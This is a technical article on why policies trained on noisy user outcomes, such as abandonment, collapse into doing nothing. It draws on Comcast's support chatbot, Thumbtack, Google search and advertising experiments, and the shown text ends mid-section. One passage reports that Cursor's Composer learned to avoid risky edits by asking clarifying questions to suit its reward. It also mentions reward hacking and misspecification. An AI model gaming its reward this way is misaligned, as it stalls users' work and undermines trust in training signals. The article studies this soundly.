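# Noisy User Outcomes as Rewards, and Why Learned Policies Drift Toward Doing Nothing

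## Outcome rewards and the option of doing nothing

Many programs have to decide whether to interrupt their users. A phone app chooses whether to send a reminder, a code editor whether to offer a completion, and a support site whether to open with a troubleshooting message. Engineers often train such programs on outcomes. They record what the user did after each decision, score that behaviour, and adjust the program to raise the score. A recurring failure of this approach is that the trained program does nothing in almost every case, even for people it could have helped.

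Take an invented support app for an internet provider. When a customer opens it, the app can show a help card offering to troubleshoot the connection, or it can show nothing. If the customer clicks the card or types a question, the session counts as "stayed" and earns a reward of 1. If the customer closes the app before doing either, the reward is 0. (The example resembles a real Comcast system that Rome, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons on off-policy methods from a notification component of a chatbot*, describe.)

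The *policy* is the rule that turns a situation into a choice. The situation is whatever the app has recorded when the policy chooses, such as error messages from the modem or the type of device. The *reward* is the number that the choice receives afterwards. The *null action* is showing nothing, and the *action rate* is the share of situations in which the policy takes any other action. The *abandonment rate* is the share of sessions in which the user leaves before doing what the designers count as engagement.

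A low action rate can be correct, since most customers may have no use for a card. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues, 2017) discusses the same choice between acting and doing nothing in HeartSteps, an app that could suggest a walk up to five times a day. A user who gets too few suggestions may lose interest in the app, while one who gets too many may feel overwhelmed or stop noticing them. *Collapse* means that the policy picks the null action almost everywhere, including where acting would help.

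The provider ultimately wants working connections and fewer phone calls, whether or not customers stay in the app. Staying is a *proxy reward*, a measurable number that training uses in place of the result the designers want. Sometimes teams have little choice but to use a proxy. At the online marketplace Thumbtack, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, wanted push notifications that led to conversions, meaning purchases, bookings or something equally valuable. But they counted conversions over 30 days, which is far too late to guide a system that learns as it runs, so the deployed system learned from a same-day signal instead.

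A *reward model* is a model trained to predict the reward from the situation and the action. The support app could use one to predict the reward for each customer with and without the card, then choose the option with the higher prediction. Developers of language models use the term for a closely related model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. A policy can also learn from rewards without a separate reward model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* training the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor by letting it vary its behaviour at random, then making the choices that earned high rewards more likely and the others less likely.

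### Why teams train on outcomes

Outcomes take almost no effort to collect, because people produce them by using the product. Cursor's autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject its suggestions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, they gather billions of tokens of user interaction per training cycle and release a new version as often as every five hours. They argue for training on real interactions partly because they are more realistic, since a simulated computer is fairly easy to build but a simulated user is much harder.

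The obvious alternative is to ask users for feedback, but direct requests can be disruptive, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, and users can ignore them. Microsoft's support bot did ask users whether its answer had solved their problem, and Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, used the reply as their main reward. They also had clicks and requests for a human agent. They liked such signals because some were very close to the company's business measures, whereas they struggled to translate the usual classifier scores, such as accuracy, into anything the business cared about.

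Easily collected feedback can still be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues mined chat logs for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and found that training on what users had said improved a model on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies a related problem, which is that behavioural data contain no definite negatives. The support app has this problem because a customer who reads the card, restarts the modem and closes the app satisfied leaves the same record as one who gave up.

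### One situation, one choice, one reward

The help card is a *contextual bandit* problem. The name refers to a gambler trying to find out which slot machine, or "bandit", pays best. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes the standard loop, in which an algorithm observes a user and the available options, chooses one, receives a reward for that choice, and uses the result to improve the next one. In the paper's test on news on Yahoo's front page, an algorithm that used information about the user got 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that did not.

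In multi-step reinforcement learning, the policy tries to maximise the sum of rewards over many steps, and each action can change the situations that follow, just as a chess move matters mostly for the positions it leads to. In a contextual bandit, as Murphy (2024) defines it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the action affects the reward but not the next situation.

Real products rarely fit that definition exactly. In the Microsoft bot, a long conversation could pass between the choice and the survey question. Karampatziakis and colleagues still credited the reward to the choice and treated everything else the bot did as part of the environment, because a single learner controlling the whole conversation would have needed far more data and engineering. As a result, the reward also includes the effects of other people's software. If a support customer stays because the chatbot's first reply was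 good, the decision about the card gets the credit.

Each row of the app's log holds a situation, an action and a reward. If the app showed the card, the row records what the customer did next, but no row records what the same customer would have done at that moment without the card. Karampatziakis and colleagues write that such systems "never observe what their users think about the actions they did not take". *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls this *partial feedback* and treats it as the feature that separates bandits from ordinary supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer.

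So a learner has to gather evidence about options that currently look worse, because its estimates of them may be wrong. Li and colleagues stress that this exploration reduces reward in the short run. The source of the data also matters. The *logging policy* is the policy that was running when the data were recorded, and a recorded action's *propensity* is the probability with which that policy chose it. If the logging policy never showed cards to web users, its log has no data on how web users respond to cards.

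### The outcome equation

One line of algebra keeps these pieces apart:

Y = b(x) + a·t(x) + e

Y is the outcome, here 1 if the customer stays and 0 if not, and x is the situation. The baseline b(x) is the chance that a customer in that situation stays with no card. The action a is 1 for showing the card and 0 for the null action. The *action effect* t(x) is the expected outcome of acting minus the expected outcome of the null action in the same situation. The last term, e, is unexplained variation that averages zero.

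Greenewald and colleagues use this split for health apps, and *Causal Effect Inference for Structured Treatments* (2021) uses the same form for treatments in general. Nie and Wager (2017) note in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that the split also holds for yes-or-no outcomes, even though its terms are fractions.

Suppose 10,000 customers open the app, and the figures (invented, like the app) are these:

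| Situation | Sessions | Stay without card, b(x) | Stay with card | Action effect, t(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modem reports errors | 2,000 | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| No errors | 8,000 | 80% | 78% | −2 points |

The best policy shows the card when the modem reports errors and otherwise shows nothing, which gives an action rate of 20%. Finding this policy requires only the last column. Greenewald and colleagues make the general point that the best action does not depend on the baseline. Yet the baseline makes up most of what the log records, and it can also be harder to model than the effects of acting. In health apps, according to *RoME* (2023), the baseline tends to shift in complicated ways with time and circumstances, while the effects of acting are much more stable.

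*External factors* are causes of the user's behaviour that the system's action does not influence. Their effect is part of b(x) if the situation x includes them, and part of e if it does not. For example, if a customer is shown a card but leaves the app because the doorbell rang, the doorbell's effect is part of e, since x does not include it.

### Noise, confounding and wrong pricing

Three faults in outcome data are easily confused because they lead to similar complaints ("the model isn't learning what we want"), but they affect different parts of the equation.

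When outcomes are noisy, e is large. A customer with modem errors who sees the card has a 60% chance of staying, but the log records only 1 or 0, so e is either +0.4 or −0.6. Its standard deviation is about 0.49, nearly five times the action effect that the learner is trying to detect. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's training signal is noisy enough that progress shows up only with large batches of data. Because e averages zero both with and without the card, noise makes it harder to tell whether acting is better than not acting, but does not by itself favor either.

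*Confounding* does bias the comparison. Here a is related to b(x) because some feature of the situation affects both which action the logging policy took and what the user did. Suppose the logging policy showed the card in 80% of sessions with modem errors and in 5% of the others. Of the 2,000 customers who saw a card, 63.6% stayed. Of the 8,000 who did not, 78.5% stayed. The card appears to lower the share who stayed by about 15 points because the policy showed most of its cards to customers who were already more likely to leave. Among the people who saw it, the card actually raised that share by 7.6 points.

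Nie and Wager give a real example from a large study of phone calls urging people to vote. The experimenters were more likely to call some kinds of people than others. In a naive comparison, a call appears to raise turnout by 4 percentage points, but in a proper analysis any effect is below 1 point.

The usual remedy is to compare the actions within the same recorded situation, x. Among sessions with modem errors alone, the app's log would correctly show 60% against 50%. This works only if x contains everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. If the logging policy responded to something unrecorded that also affected the outcome, e no longer averages zero for both actions, and comparing within recorded situations does not remove the resulting bias.

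The reward itself can misvalue acting or not acting. Even if the equation for Y is well understood, training may maximise some other number. Suppose the provider stops rewarding whether customers stay, and instead gives 1 for a clicked card, −1 for an ignored card, and 0 for the null action. If 30% of customers with modem errors click, showing them the card earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. The null action earns 0, so training favours it, although the card would have kept ten more customers in every hundred. Removing the penalty causes the opposite mistake. A card can then earn a positive reward and the null action never can, so everyone gets a card.

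Something like this happened to Composer. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, with no penalty for code it did not write, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed the editing rate falling and changed the reward.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes a related idea, "misweighting", in which a proxy covers the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification more broadly, as any failure of the proxy to preserve the true objective's order of preference. The emphasis on order seems right here, because a proxy can be off by a constant or measured on a strange scale without doing harm, as long as it ranks the actions correctly.

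A signal can correlate with the goal across users and still rank the actions wrongly. Thumbtack's same-day signal correlated with conversion from one user to the next, but across the five messages the system could send, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of about −0.8, so the signal tended to be higher for messages that converted worse. Five messages are too few to settle the matter, and they call the evidence directional. They also built an artificial case where the truth was known. In it, the proxy correlated at +0.77 with the goal across users but ranked the messages in exactly the reverse order, and the policy that maximised it did 50% worse than choosing at random. A correlation across users can come almost entirely from the b(x) term in the equation, because people who are inclined to buy also tend to click, while the choice between actions depends on t(x).

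More data helps with noise, but if the data are confounded or the reward assigns the wrong values to outcomes, it only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Randomising the action removes confounding by breaking the link between a and b(x), but no method of collecting data corrects a reward that misvalues outcomes.

Even with a well-specified reward and randomised data, the learner can still go wrong. A reward model may predict Y accurately by fitting b(x), which accounts for most of the predictable variation, and still get t(x) badly wrong. And once a policy has moved to the null action, a is 0 in every row of its logs, so the term a·t(x) is also 0, whatever the true action effect may be.

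## The Comcast chatbot model that stopped showing help cards

Comcast, an American cable company, has a customer-service chatbot called the Xfinity Assistant, which is a real counterpart to the invented support app. Over more than two years, Rome and colleagues trained models to decide whether the chatbot should greet a customer by offering help. Many of their attempts produced a model that almost never offered help.

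When a customer opens the app, one component picks among three options: a card offering to troubleshoot the internet connection, one for the television service, or no card. Business rules attached to the customer's account limit which cards are available. A separate language system handles everything the customer types afterwards. Comcast wanted to learn of problems before customers did and to reduce calls to customer service (Pinckernell and Rome, 2020, *Operationalizing Streaming Telemetry and Machine Learning Model Serving*). The live experiments date from 2019, and the product has changed since. Comcast (2025) told investors that a new AI engine now supports the Xfinity Assistant.

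### Guessing who needs help

The model relied mainly on telemetry, the status reports that modems and television boxes send automatically. Most devices sent their errors and system messages every 15 minutes. The production model used about 750 error keys, including ones for lost connections, reboots and restarted processes. The team counted how often each key appeared over 3 or 24 hours and treated the keys like words in a document, using a standard weighting that gives rare words more importance than common ones.

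About 80 more features summarised the home Wi-Fi over several hours, including signal strength and how crowded the wireless channel was. For television, the model had only the errors shown on the customer's screen. These were rare, so the TV card came up much less often than the internet card.

The policy used a linear reward model. The model predicted the reward for showing the internet card from internet features only, the reward for showing the TV card from TV features only, and the reward for showing no card from both.

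The project began with about 30,000 data points a month, which grew to roughly 200,000 within a year and to over 1,000,000 after two years. This is a small amount of data for the field. The Yahoo news data that Li and colleagues used contained over 33 million events, and Rome and colleagues note that most published applications generate millions of examples a day. Comcast's data also changed over time, because firmware updates altered the telemetry, and outages and promotions affected who opened the app and why.

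### Abandonment as the target

The team wanted to lower the abandonment rate. They counted a customer as abandoning if they left the app before clicking a notification or typing a question, the same rule as in the invented app. This rule can make the chatbot look better than it is, because a customer who clicks the card and gets no useful help still counts as having stayed.

Rome and colleagues say that a good card can reduce abandonment by giving the customer something to click, and that a wrong card can increase it by putting off a customer who would otherwise have typed a question. But people also open the chatbot for reasons unrelated to troubleshooting, such as a billing question, and Rome and colleagues conclude that such external factors make abandonment a noisy reward.

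In an experiment at Comcast, Pinckernell and Rome randomly withheld the help card from some of the customers whom the model had selected to receive one. Showing the card improved the abandonment rate by 40%. They do not report how many customers took part or how uncertain the figure is. Part of the gain also follows from how abandonment is defined, because customers without a card had no card to click. Still, the random split means that the card caused the difference, so abandonment did respond to well-placed cards.

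Badly placed help cards also affected the abandonment rate. For two weeks near the end of 2019, Rome and colleagues compared several policies on about 700,000 users. One chose among the three options at random, so it offered troubleshooting to many people who didn't need it. Its abandonment rate was 56.2% higher than the production policy's, in relative terms. The actual rates are secret, but if the production policy lost 20% of customers, the random one lost about 31%. The random policy also withheld cards from some customers who needed them, but they were a minority, so unwanted cards probably account for most of the gap.

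This complicates the idea that the system barely controls the signal, because careless use of cards changed abandonment a lot. It also means that a model that learned to show most customers nothing would have learned something true. But Comcast's models went too far and stopped showing cards.

### Models that chose "no card"

Many of the rewards the team built from abandonment alone led to models that "virtually only recommended the null action". Other models did show cards but failed to improve the business metrics in testing.

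Rewarding clicks alone caused the opposite problem, because the model had no incentive to choose "no card". The team eventually settled on a blend of clicks and abandonment and found the weights by trial and error. Pinckernell and Rome call crafting reward functions more an art than a science.

To follow progress, the team tracked two other numbers that the model influenced more directly: the share of cards that customers clicked and the share of sessions with a card. They needed both because a model can get an excellent click rate by showing only a few cards to the customers most likely to want them.

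Rome and colleagues give figures for only one collapse, in a comparison of three training methods. They trained each model on about 100,000 sessions and tested it on about 10,000 others in which the app had chosen its actions at random. The first method trains an ordinary reward model. The second does the same but gives more weight to actions that the logging policy rarely took. The third, called *policy gradient*, uses no reward model and makes well-rewarded actions more likely, as Cursor's training does.

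| Training method | Sessions with internet card | Sessions with TV card | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rewards | 2.36% | 3.07% | 667 |
| Predicting rewards, weighted | 11.12% | 2.71% | 555 |
| Policy gradient | 0.394% | 0% | 14 |

The policy-gradient model showed a card in about 39 of every 10,000 sessions, and never showed the TV card. Its estimated click rate was 72% higher than that of the policy that recorded the test data, but the paper calls this click rate suspect. The *effective sample size* (last column), roughly the number of fully informative examples that the test data contain about a given model, was 14, out of 8,320 sessions with a card.

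The 0.394% rate was probably too low, although troubleshooting was rare enough to make a low rate plausible. The researchers would not release a model that showed so few cards. When they later shifted its output to make "no card" less likely, it performed about as well as the best alternative at the higher action rates. This suggests that the model had learned which customers were likely to click, but that something in the training had set the threshold for showing a card far too high.

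All three models learned from the same log, and the paper gives only one reward setting for its experiments, so the noise was presumably the same for each. Yet the weighted method showed cards in almost 14% of sessions, while policy gradient showed them in less than 0.5%. Noise may have contributed to the collapse, but it cannot explain why one method collapsed and the others did not. The reward setting was the blended reward, so the table does not measure what happened under abandonment alone.

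### Why news recommenders had not met the problem

On Yahoo's front page, Li and colleagues counted a click on an article as 1 and anything else as 0. This reward was noisy too, since readers surely ignored articles for many reasons unrelated to which one was chosen. But noise could only lead the learner to pick a worse article, because it did not have the option of showing none.

Other support bots had the same protection. One part of Microsoft's bot suggested up to six solutions before the user had typed anything. Karampatziakis and colleagues report that when the model's confidence was low, the bot fell back on six fixed suggestions chosen by editors, so it still showed the user something.

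Comcast's earlier system for the same app also had no "show nothing" action. In *Using AI to Improve the Customer Experience*, Burg, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a bandit to choose which buttons to show from more than 300 types. A clicked button got a reward of 1, and the buttons shown beside it got 0.5 each. If the user clicked none of them, every button got −1, even if the user had typed a question instead. The best possible average reward for a button is therefore negative wherever fewer than half of users click anything. This did no harm because the bandit had to show buttons anyway and only needed to find the least bad ones. If it had also had a "show nothing" action with a reward of 0, that action would have had the highest average reward in all those situations.

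Rome and colleagues contrast their system with news recommenders and search engines, which always return something and would not benefit from returning nothing. They present the null action, along with the small number of options, as a major difference from earlier work.

Earlier systems also had the option of doing nothing. In the algorithm that Greenewald and colleagues proposed for health apps in 2017, the program selects the most promising suggestion and then decides whether to send it. The probability of sending can't fall below a fixed minimum, which prevents a complete collapse. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook used reinforcement learning to manage push notifications, which a system can always withhold. In the live test it reports, the new model at first performed about as well as the older system, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on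 data it had generated itself. So a null action makes collapse possible but not inevitable, even for a model that learns from its own behaviour.

### A practitioner's diagnosis

Rome and colleagues give three slightly different explanations for the collapse. In their introduction, they emphasise that external factors make abandonment noisy. When they present their correction for trained models, they write that some loss functions, the formulas that training minimises, caused a model to favour the null action. In their summary, they attribute the collapse to a combination of the null action, the few available options and the noisy reward. These explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. More data should help against noise, but a team might have to replace an unsuitable loss function.

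Separating these causes would take a controlled comparison that trains the same model on the same sessions and varies only how noisy the rewards are. The paper does not include one, and it was hardly necessary for improving the product, since the correction worked. The paper also does not report how many rewards failed or how often the resulting models showed a card.

The missing formulas matter most here because without them we don't know whether the failed rewards penalised ignored cards, as one reward did in the invented app. That makes it hard to tell whether noise hid the cards' benefit or the reward itself made "no card" the best choice.

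For business reasons, Comcast also publishes only relative differences in its abandonment rates. A 40% improvement could mean a fall from 50% to 30% or from 5% to 3%, and the outcome's random variation differs between those cases. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how noisy the reward was.

Results also varied widely from one training set to the next, which the team attributed to having little data. The early models did not account for whether a customer was using the website, a phone app or some other channel. The logs contained errors too. When the team released their random policy, one action appeared three times as often as the others, which exposed a fault in how the system recorded sessions. In other sessions, the app had combined a card with a second notification, which the team discovered only because a researcher happened to open the Xfinity Assistant to fix their own service.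 The team does not say whether any of these problems affected the models that collapsed, but any of them could have made a useful card look worse than it was.

The candidates that showed cards without improving the metrics may need a separate explanation. Thumbtack's push-notification test also produced no overall business gain, which Lee and colleagues traced to the messages themselves. Among the users who produced most of the conversions, the best and worst of the five messages differed by about as much as chance alone would produce, so no choice of reward could have produced an improvement. This explanation fits Comcast less well. An internet card, a TV card and an empty screen are plainly different to a customer, and Comcast found a large effect when it tested withholding cards. Those candidates could therefore have produced a benefit, at least among the customers the later model selected,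 but did not.

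## How little of an abandonment figure the system controls

An abandonment in Comcast's data shows that a customer left, but not why. The customer may have decided to phone instead, been interrupted, noticed the connection had come back, or found the card irritating. A different card could have prevented only some of these departures.

Search companies ran into this ambiguity earlier and have studied it more closely, because a results page can give users everything they need without a click.

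### Good abandonment

Search engines used to treat a query without a click as a failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, Google, 2009) argued that this was often wrong. In a *good abandonment*, the user finds the answer on the results page and doesn't need to click or search again.

Li, Huffman and Tokuda sampled abandoned queries from a week of Google's logs in autumn 2008, counting a query as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They then judged by hand whether an ideal results page could have answered each query. It could have answered between 19.0% of them, on Japanese PCs, and 54.8%, on American phones. These figures are upper bounds on the share that were actually answered, because the real page often fell short of the ideal. Among the queries an ideal page could have answered, they found that the real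 page had clearly or possibly met the need for 70% on phones and 56% on PCs.

The researchers' judgments were partly guesswork, as one of them discovered while watching a basketball game. He searched for "iupui", the name of one of the teams, to find out which university it stood for. He found the answer on the results page and left without clicking anything. The researchers would have coded this as a bad abandonment, since people who search for an organisation's name usually want its website.

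Asking users why they abandoned a search avoids some of the guesswork. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) collected people's reasons at the moment they gave up. It reports that satisfaction was a common reason, but that one abandonment in five had nothing to do with satisfaction.

Most products cannot keep asking users whether they were satisfied, so researchers have tried to recognise good abandonment from behaviour. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues had 60 people look up simple facts on a phone, such as a recent sports score, and rate their satisfaction. Of the 461 abandoned queries they analysed, 148 had satisfied the user, so calling every abandonment bad would be right 68% of the time. Their best model, which used scrolling, reading time and session history, was right 75% of the time.

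On a larger set of real queries, the model reached 68%, compared with 55% for calling everything bad. Paid judges labeled those queries, and the first two judges of a query agreed only 73% of the time. If people who can see both the query and the results page disagree that often, a training log that records only that the user left contains very little information about satisfaction.

Williams and colleagues could have done slightly better by giving the model features that described what was on the page, such as whether it included a weather forecast. They mostly avoided such features because a search engine might then learn to show weather forecasts everywhere to raise its score. Signals that the system controls more directly are also easier for it to manipulate.

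### AI summaries and searches without clicks

Google now puts AI-written summaries above many of its search results, which gives people more reason to leave without clicking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults ended their browsing session after 26% of the results pages with a summary and 16% of those without one.

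That gap does not isolate the effect of the summaries. Searches of ten words or more produced a summary 53% of the time, compared with 8% for searches of one or two words, and people who type long questions may behave differently anyway. Pew Research Center also had to re-run the searches in April to find out which produced summaries, so it probably misclassified some. It counted a session as over if the user left the browser for just five seconds.

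A randomised experiment gives a clearer answer. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid people to install a browser extension that hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group. Among searches that triggered a summary, 72% ended without a click to an outside website when the summary was visible, and 54% when the extension hid it. For searches with no summary to hide, the two groups behaved almost identically. (Agarwal and Sen have since revised the estimates slightly upwards.)

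Both groups gave similar ratings for how easily they found information and how good the results were, even though clicking changed by 18 points. The survey came after two weeks, so it could easily have missed small differences between individual searches.

Here the system has a lot of control over the figure, but the figure no longer tracks what the designers presumably want. If Google trained a policy to minimise searches without clicks, then even with unlimited data the policy would learn to withhold summaries, which is the null action in this setting.

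Comcast's opening screen offered much less to read than a page of search results, so fewer of its customers than search users could have left satisfied. The bigger problem was probably customers who left for reasons unrelated to the card. How much they obscure the card's effect can be calculated.

### How many sessions a test needs

Suppose the support app from the first section shows the card to a random half of its customers and compares the abandonment rates of the two halves, or *arms*. The number of sessions needed in each arm is roughly

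n = 16·p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the abandonment rate and d is the difference that the team hopes to detect.

The formula follows from how much two averages vary by chance. A yes-or-no outcome has variance p(1 − p), so the difference between the average outcomes of two arms with n sessions each has variance 2p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that variance. By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, which requires the real effect to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives a constant of 2 × 2.8², or about 15.7, the figure also given in Avast's *Sample size*, a page of software documentation. Practitioners round it up to 16.

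If 40% of customers abandon the app and the card lowers that by 2 percentage points, each arm needs 16 × 0.24/0.02² = 9,600 sessions. But suppose the card can help only a tenth of customers, lowering abandonment by 2 points among them and doing nothing for the rest. The average effect across all customers is then 0.2 points. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many sessions, or 960,000 per arm.

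The early Comcast project had about 30,000 data points a month, which gives the following waiting times for a two-arm test:

| Test | Effect in the sessions compared | Sessions compared, per arm | Time at 30,000 sessions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions, and all can benefit | 2 points | 9,600 | About 3 weeks |
| All sessions, but only a tenth can benefit | 0.2 points | 960,000 | 64 months |
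| Only the tenth that can benefit | 2 points | 9,600 | 6.4 months |

The last row shows the usual solution, *triggered analysis*, which includes only the users a feature could have affected. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) explains that when a feature can affect only a few users, analysing everyone often makes the test too weak. The support app could do this by counting only sessions in which the modem had reported errors before the app chose whether to show a card.

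This works to the extent that the team already knows which customers can benefit, which is what the model is meant to learn. A rule that is too broad brings back the dilution, and one that is too narrow leaves out customers the card would have helped. The model also has to learn more than a single average effect. If the card helps with one type of modem error but not another, the team needs enough sessions of each type to detect the difference in effect.

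Comcast's results fit this arithmetic. The 40% improvement in its card-withholding experiment came from customers the model had already selected. If 40% of them would have left without a card, the improvement is a fall of 16 percentage points, which a test could detect with about 150 customers per arm. If the same customers made up a tenth of all sessions, a test on everyone would need about 15,000 per arm. The signal can therefore be strong for a policy that already places its cards well but very weak for one still learning where to place them.

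Even a large effect on the abandonment rate explains little of the variation in which customers leave. R² measures the share of the variation in an outcome that a given cause accounts for. For two equal arms, it is a quarter of (d/σ)², where d is the difference between the arms' average outcomes and σ is the outcome's standard deviation. A 2-point effect on a 40% abandonment rate accounts for about 0.04% of the variation in who leaves. Even if Comcast's random policy lost 31% of customers and its production policy 20%, the choice between them would account for less than 2% of the variation, so a learner that sees one session at a time would mostly see variation from other sources.

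### Lewis and Rao on advertising

The best-known measurements of this problem come from advertising. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 randomised experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on ads. Lewis and Rao could link each person's ads to that person's purchases, including those in shops, so they did not have to rely on proxies such as clicks.

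Most people bought nothing during a campaign and a few spent a lot, so in the median campaign the standard deviation of sales per person was almost ten times the mean. Online ads are also cheap, so a campaign can pay for itself with a tiny effect per person. Lewis and Rao describe a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per customer. To earn a 25% return, it has to raise sales by 35 cents per person, when average sales are $7 and the standard deviation is $75.

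The campaign's R² is 0.0000054. An experiment with two million people would detect its effect about 95% of the time, but one with 200,000 people would miss it 74% of the time. When the smaller experiment does detect the effect, it will usually overestimate its size, because only an unusually large estimate can be distinguished from noise.

Most of the 25 real experiments were too small to answer the questions an advertiser would ask. Ten could reliably distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect on sales, and only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), concludes that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks of data.

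Abandonment is much less volatile than sales because a session can be abandoned only once. With 60% of customers staying, the standard deviation of staying is about 0.8 times its mean. The support app's effect can still be as small relative to the noise as an ad's, because it is diluted across many sessions whose outcome the card doesn't change. The app's 0.2-point average effect has an R² of 0.0000042, slightly lower than that of the typical ad campaign.

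A weak effect also makes confounding more dangerous. Lewis and Rao describe an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 for each extra purchase, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the advertiser targets people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference is 600 times as large as the ad's effect. The support app has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the customers who see cards are one percentage point more likely to leave for other reasons, that difference is five times the 0.2-point benefit, and the cards will appear to do harm.

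Lewis and Rao studied large, well-known advertisers, and they warn that their findings may not apply to small firms or new products, where an ad might change sales by much more. The campaigns were also short, whereas a chatbot can collect data for years. Once Comcast had a million data points a month, it could have finished even the 64-month test in about two months.

### Clicks have no baseline

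A click on the card is a far more responsive measure, because nobody can click a card that the app has not shown. The baseline b(x) for clicks is therefore zero in every situation, and the action effect t(x) is the probability of a click, which the app can estimate without a comparison group.

But clicks also exaggerate the benefit. In the invented app, 30% of customers with modem errors click the card, yet the card raises the share who stay by only 10 points. Unless the card also drove some customers away, two-thirds of those who clicked would have stayed without it, for instance by typing a question. Abandonment comes closer than clicks to measuring whether the card made a difference.

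### Leaving as accumulated annoyance

So far, we have treated a user's departure as noisy evidence about a single decision. In a longer interaction, it may be evidence about several, because a user may put up with a series of poor decisions before leaving, and all of them can affect when the user leaves.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, turn this idea into a model. Each action in each situation has a hidden cost to the person, and the costs add up. After every step, the person ends the interaction with probability

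1/(1 + e^(−(C − b)))

where C is the total cost so far and b is a constant that sets how often people leave when nothing has bothered them. (This b is unrelated to the baseline b(x).) If b is 3, a person with no accumulated cost has about a 5% chance of leaving at each step. After one annoyance with a cost of 1, the chance is 12%, and after three of them it is 50%. Costs can also be negative, so a good experience can make up for an earlier mistake.

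The learner never observes the costs, but it can estimate them by finding the values that best explain when people left or stayed. Each step at which the person stays is also evidence, so a session of 30 steps provides up to 30 observations, whereas the help card provides one. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated cost shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the learner has tried that action in that situation. The costs are harder to estimate when people almost always or almost never leave, because an extra annoyance then hardly changes the probability of leaving.

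The practical method trains three networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest of their estimates. This optimistic choice makes the policy more likely to try actions whose costs are still uncertain. The policy also takes the accumulated cost as an input, and it gives less weight to future rewards when the person is likely to leave first.

The method was tested on a driving game in which the policy earned rewards for overtaking other cars. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked it when the car collected coins, and the only sign of this was that the passenger sometimes ended the ride. The method averaged 8.7. Standard training that ignored the early endings scored 5.3, and adding a fixed penalty for each ending raised this to 5.9.

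For another version, five people watched recorded drives and stopped them when they felt "continual discomfort". The researchers trained a simulated passenger on the resulting 512 stops. The basic method scored 8.3, against 7.4 for the fixed penalty, a small difference given how much the scores varied between runs. A variant that also subtracted the estimated costs from the reward scored 11.8. In four simplified Atari games, the best variant of the method beat the best standard method by 80% to 410%.

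So a policy can learn a good deal about what people dislike from their departures, at least when its behaviour causes most of them. The experiments were favourable because the simulated passenger who disliked coins followed the same formula that the learner assumed, and the human supervisors had instructions to react to the driving. None of the supervisors had to leave for an unrelated reason.

Tennenholtz and colleagues say their main assumption is that costs add up. People may instead forgive ten small mistakes and leave after one serious one. The method does tolerate some errors about memory, since assuming that the passenger remembered half or twice as much as they did made little difference to most scores.

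For a support app, the constant b is probably the more doubtful part. It can represent interruptions that happen to everyone at the same steady rate, but not a mix of customers who came to fix their modem and customers who came about a bill, unless the recorded situation distinguishes them. If it doesn't, the learner may wrongly attribute departures to the app's actions when the customer's purpose explains them.

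This model also fits the help card poorly, because the app makes only one choice, when the customer arrives. A customer who abandons has by definition done nothing since, so the session contains no sequence of annoyances to analyse. A coding assistant that makes hundreds of suggestions in an afternoon would suit the model better. The rewards also differ, because the driving policy earned its reward by overtaking, while a card policy trained on abandonment alone is rewarded only when the customer stays.

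## Why noise alone does not favour inaction, and what does

Unless the log is confounded, noise that hides the benefit of acting is not enough to explain why the learner collapses into inaction. The noise term e in the outcome equation averages zero with and without the card, so the card has the higher expected outcome whenever t(x) is positive, however large the noise is.

Real learners choose actions using a limited log, so noise does cause mistakes. Suppose the log contains 300 sessions with the card and 300 without for one kind of modem error. With an abandonment rate near 40%, the outcome has a variance of 0.24, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2 × 0.24/300) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. If the card truly lowers abandonment by 3 percentage points, noise will make it look harmful about 23% of the time, and if it truly raises abandonment by the same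 amount, noise will make it look helpful equally often.

More noise pushes both error rates towards 50%. A policy that chose by coin toss would show the card half the time, and one that picked at random among Comcast's three options would show a card two-thirds of the time. Comcast's policy-gradient model showed one in 0.4% of sessions.

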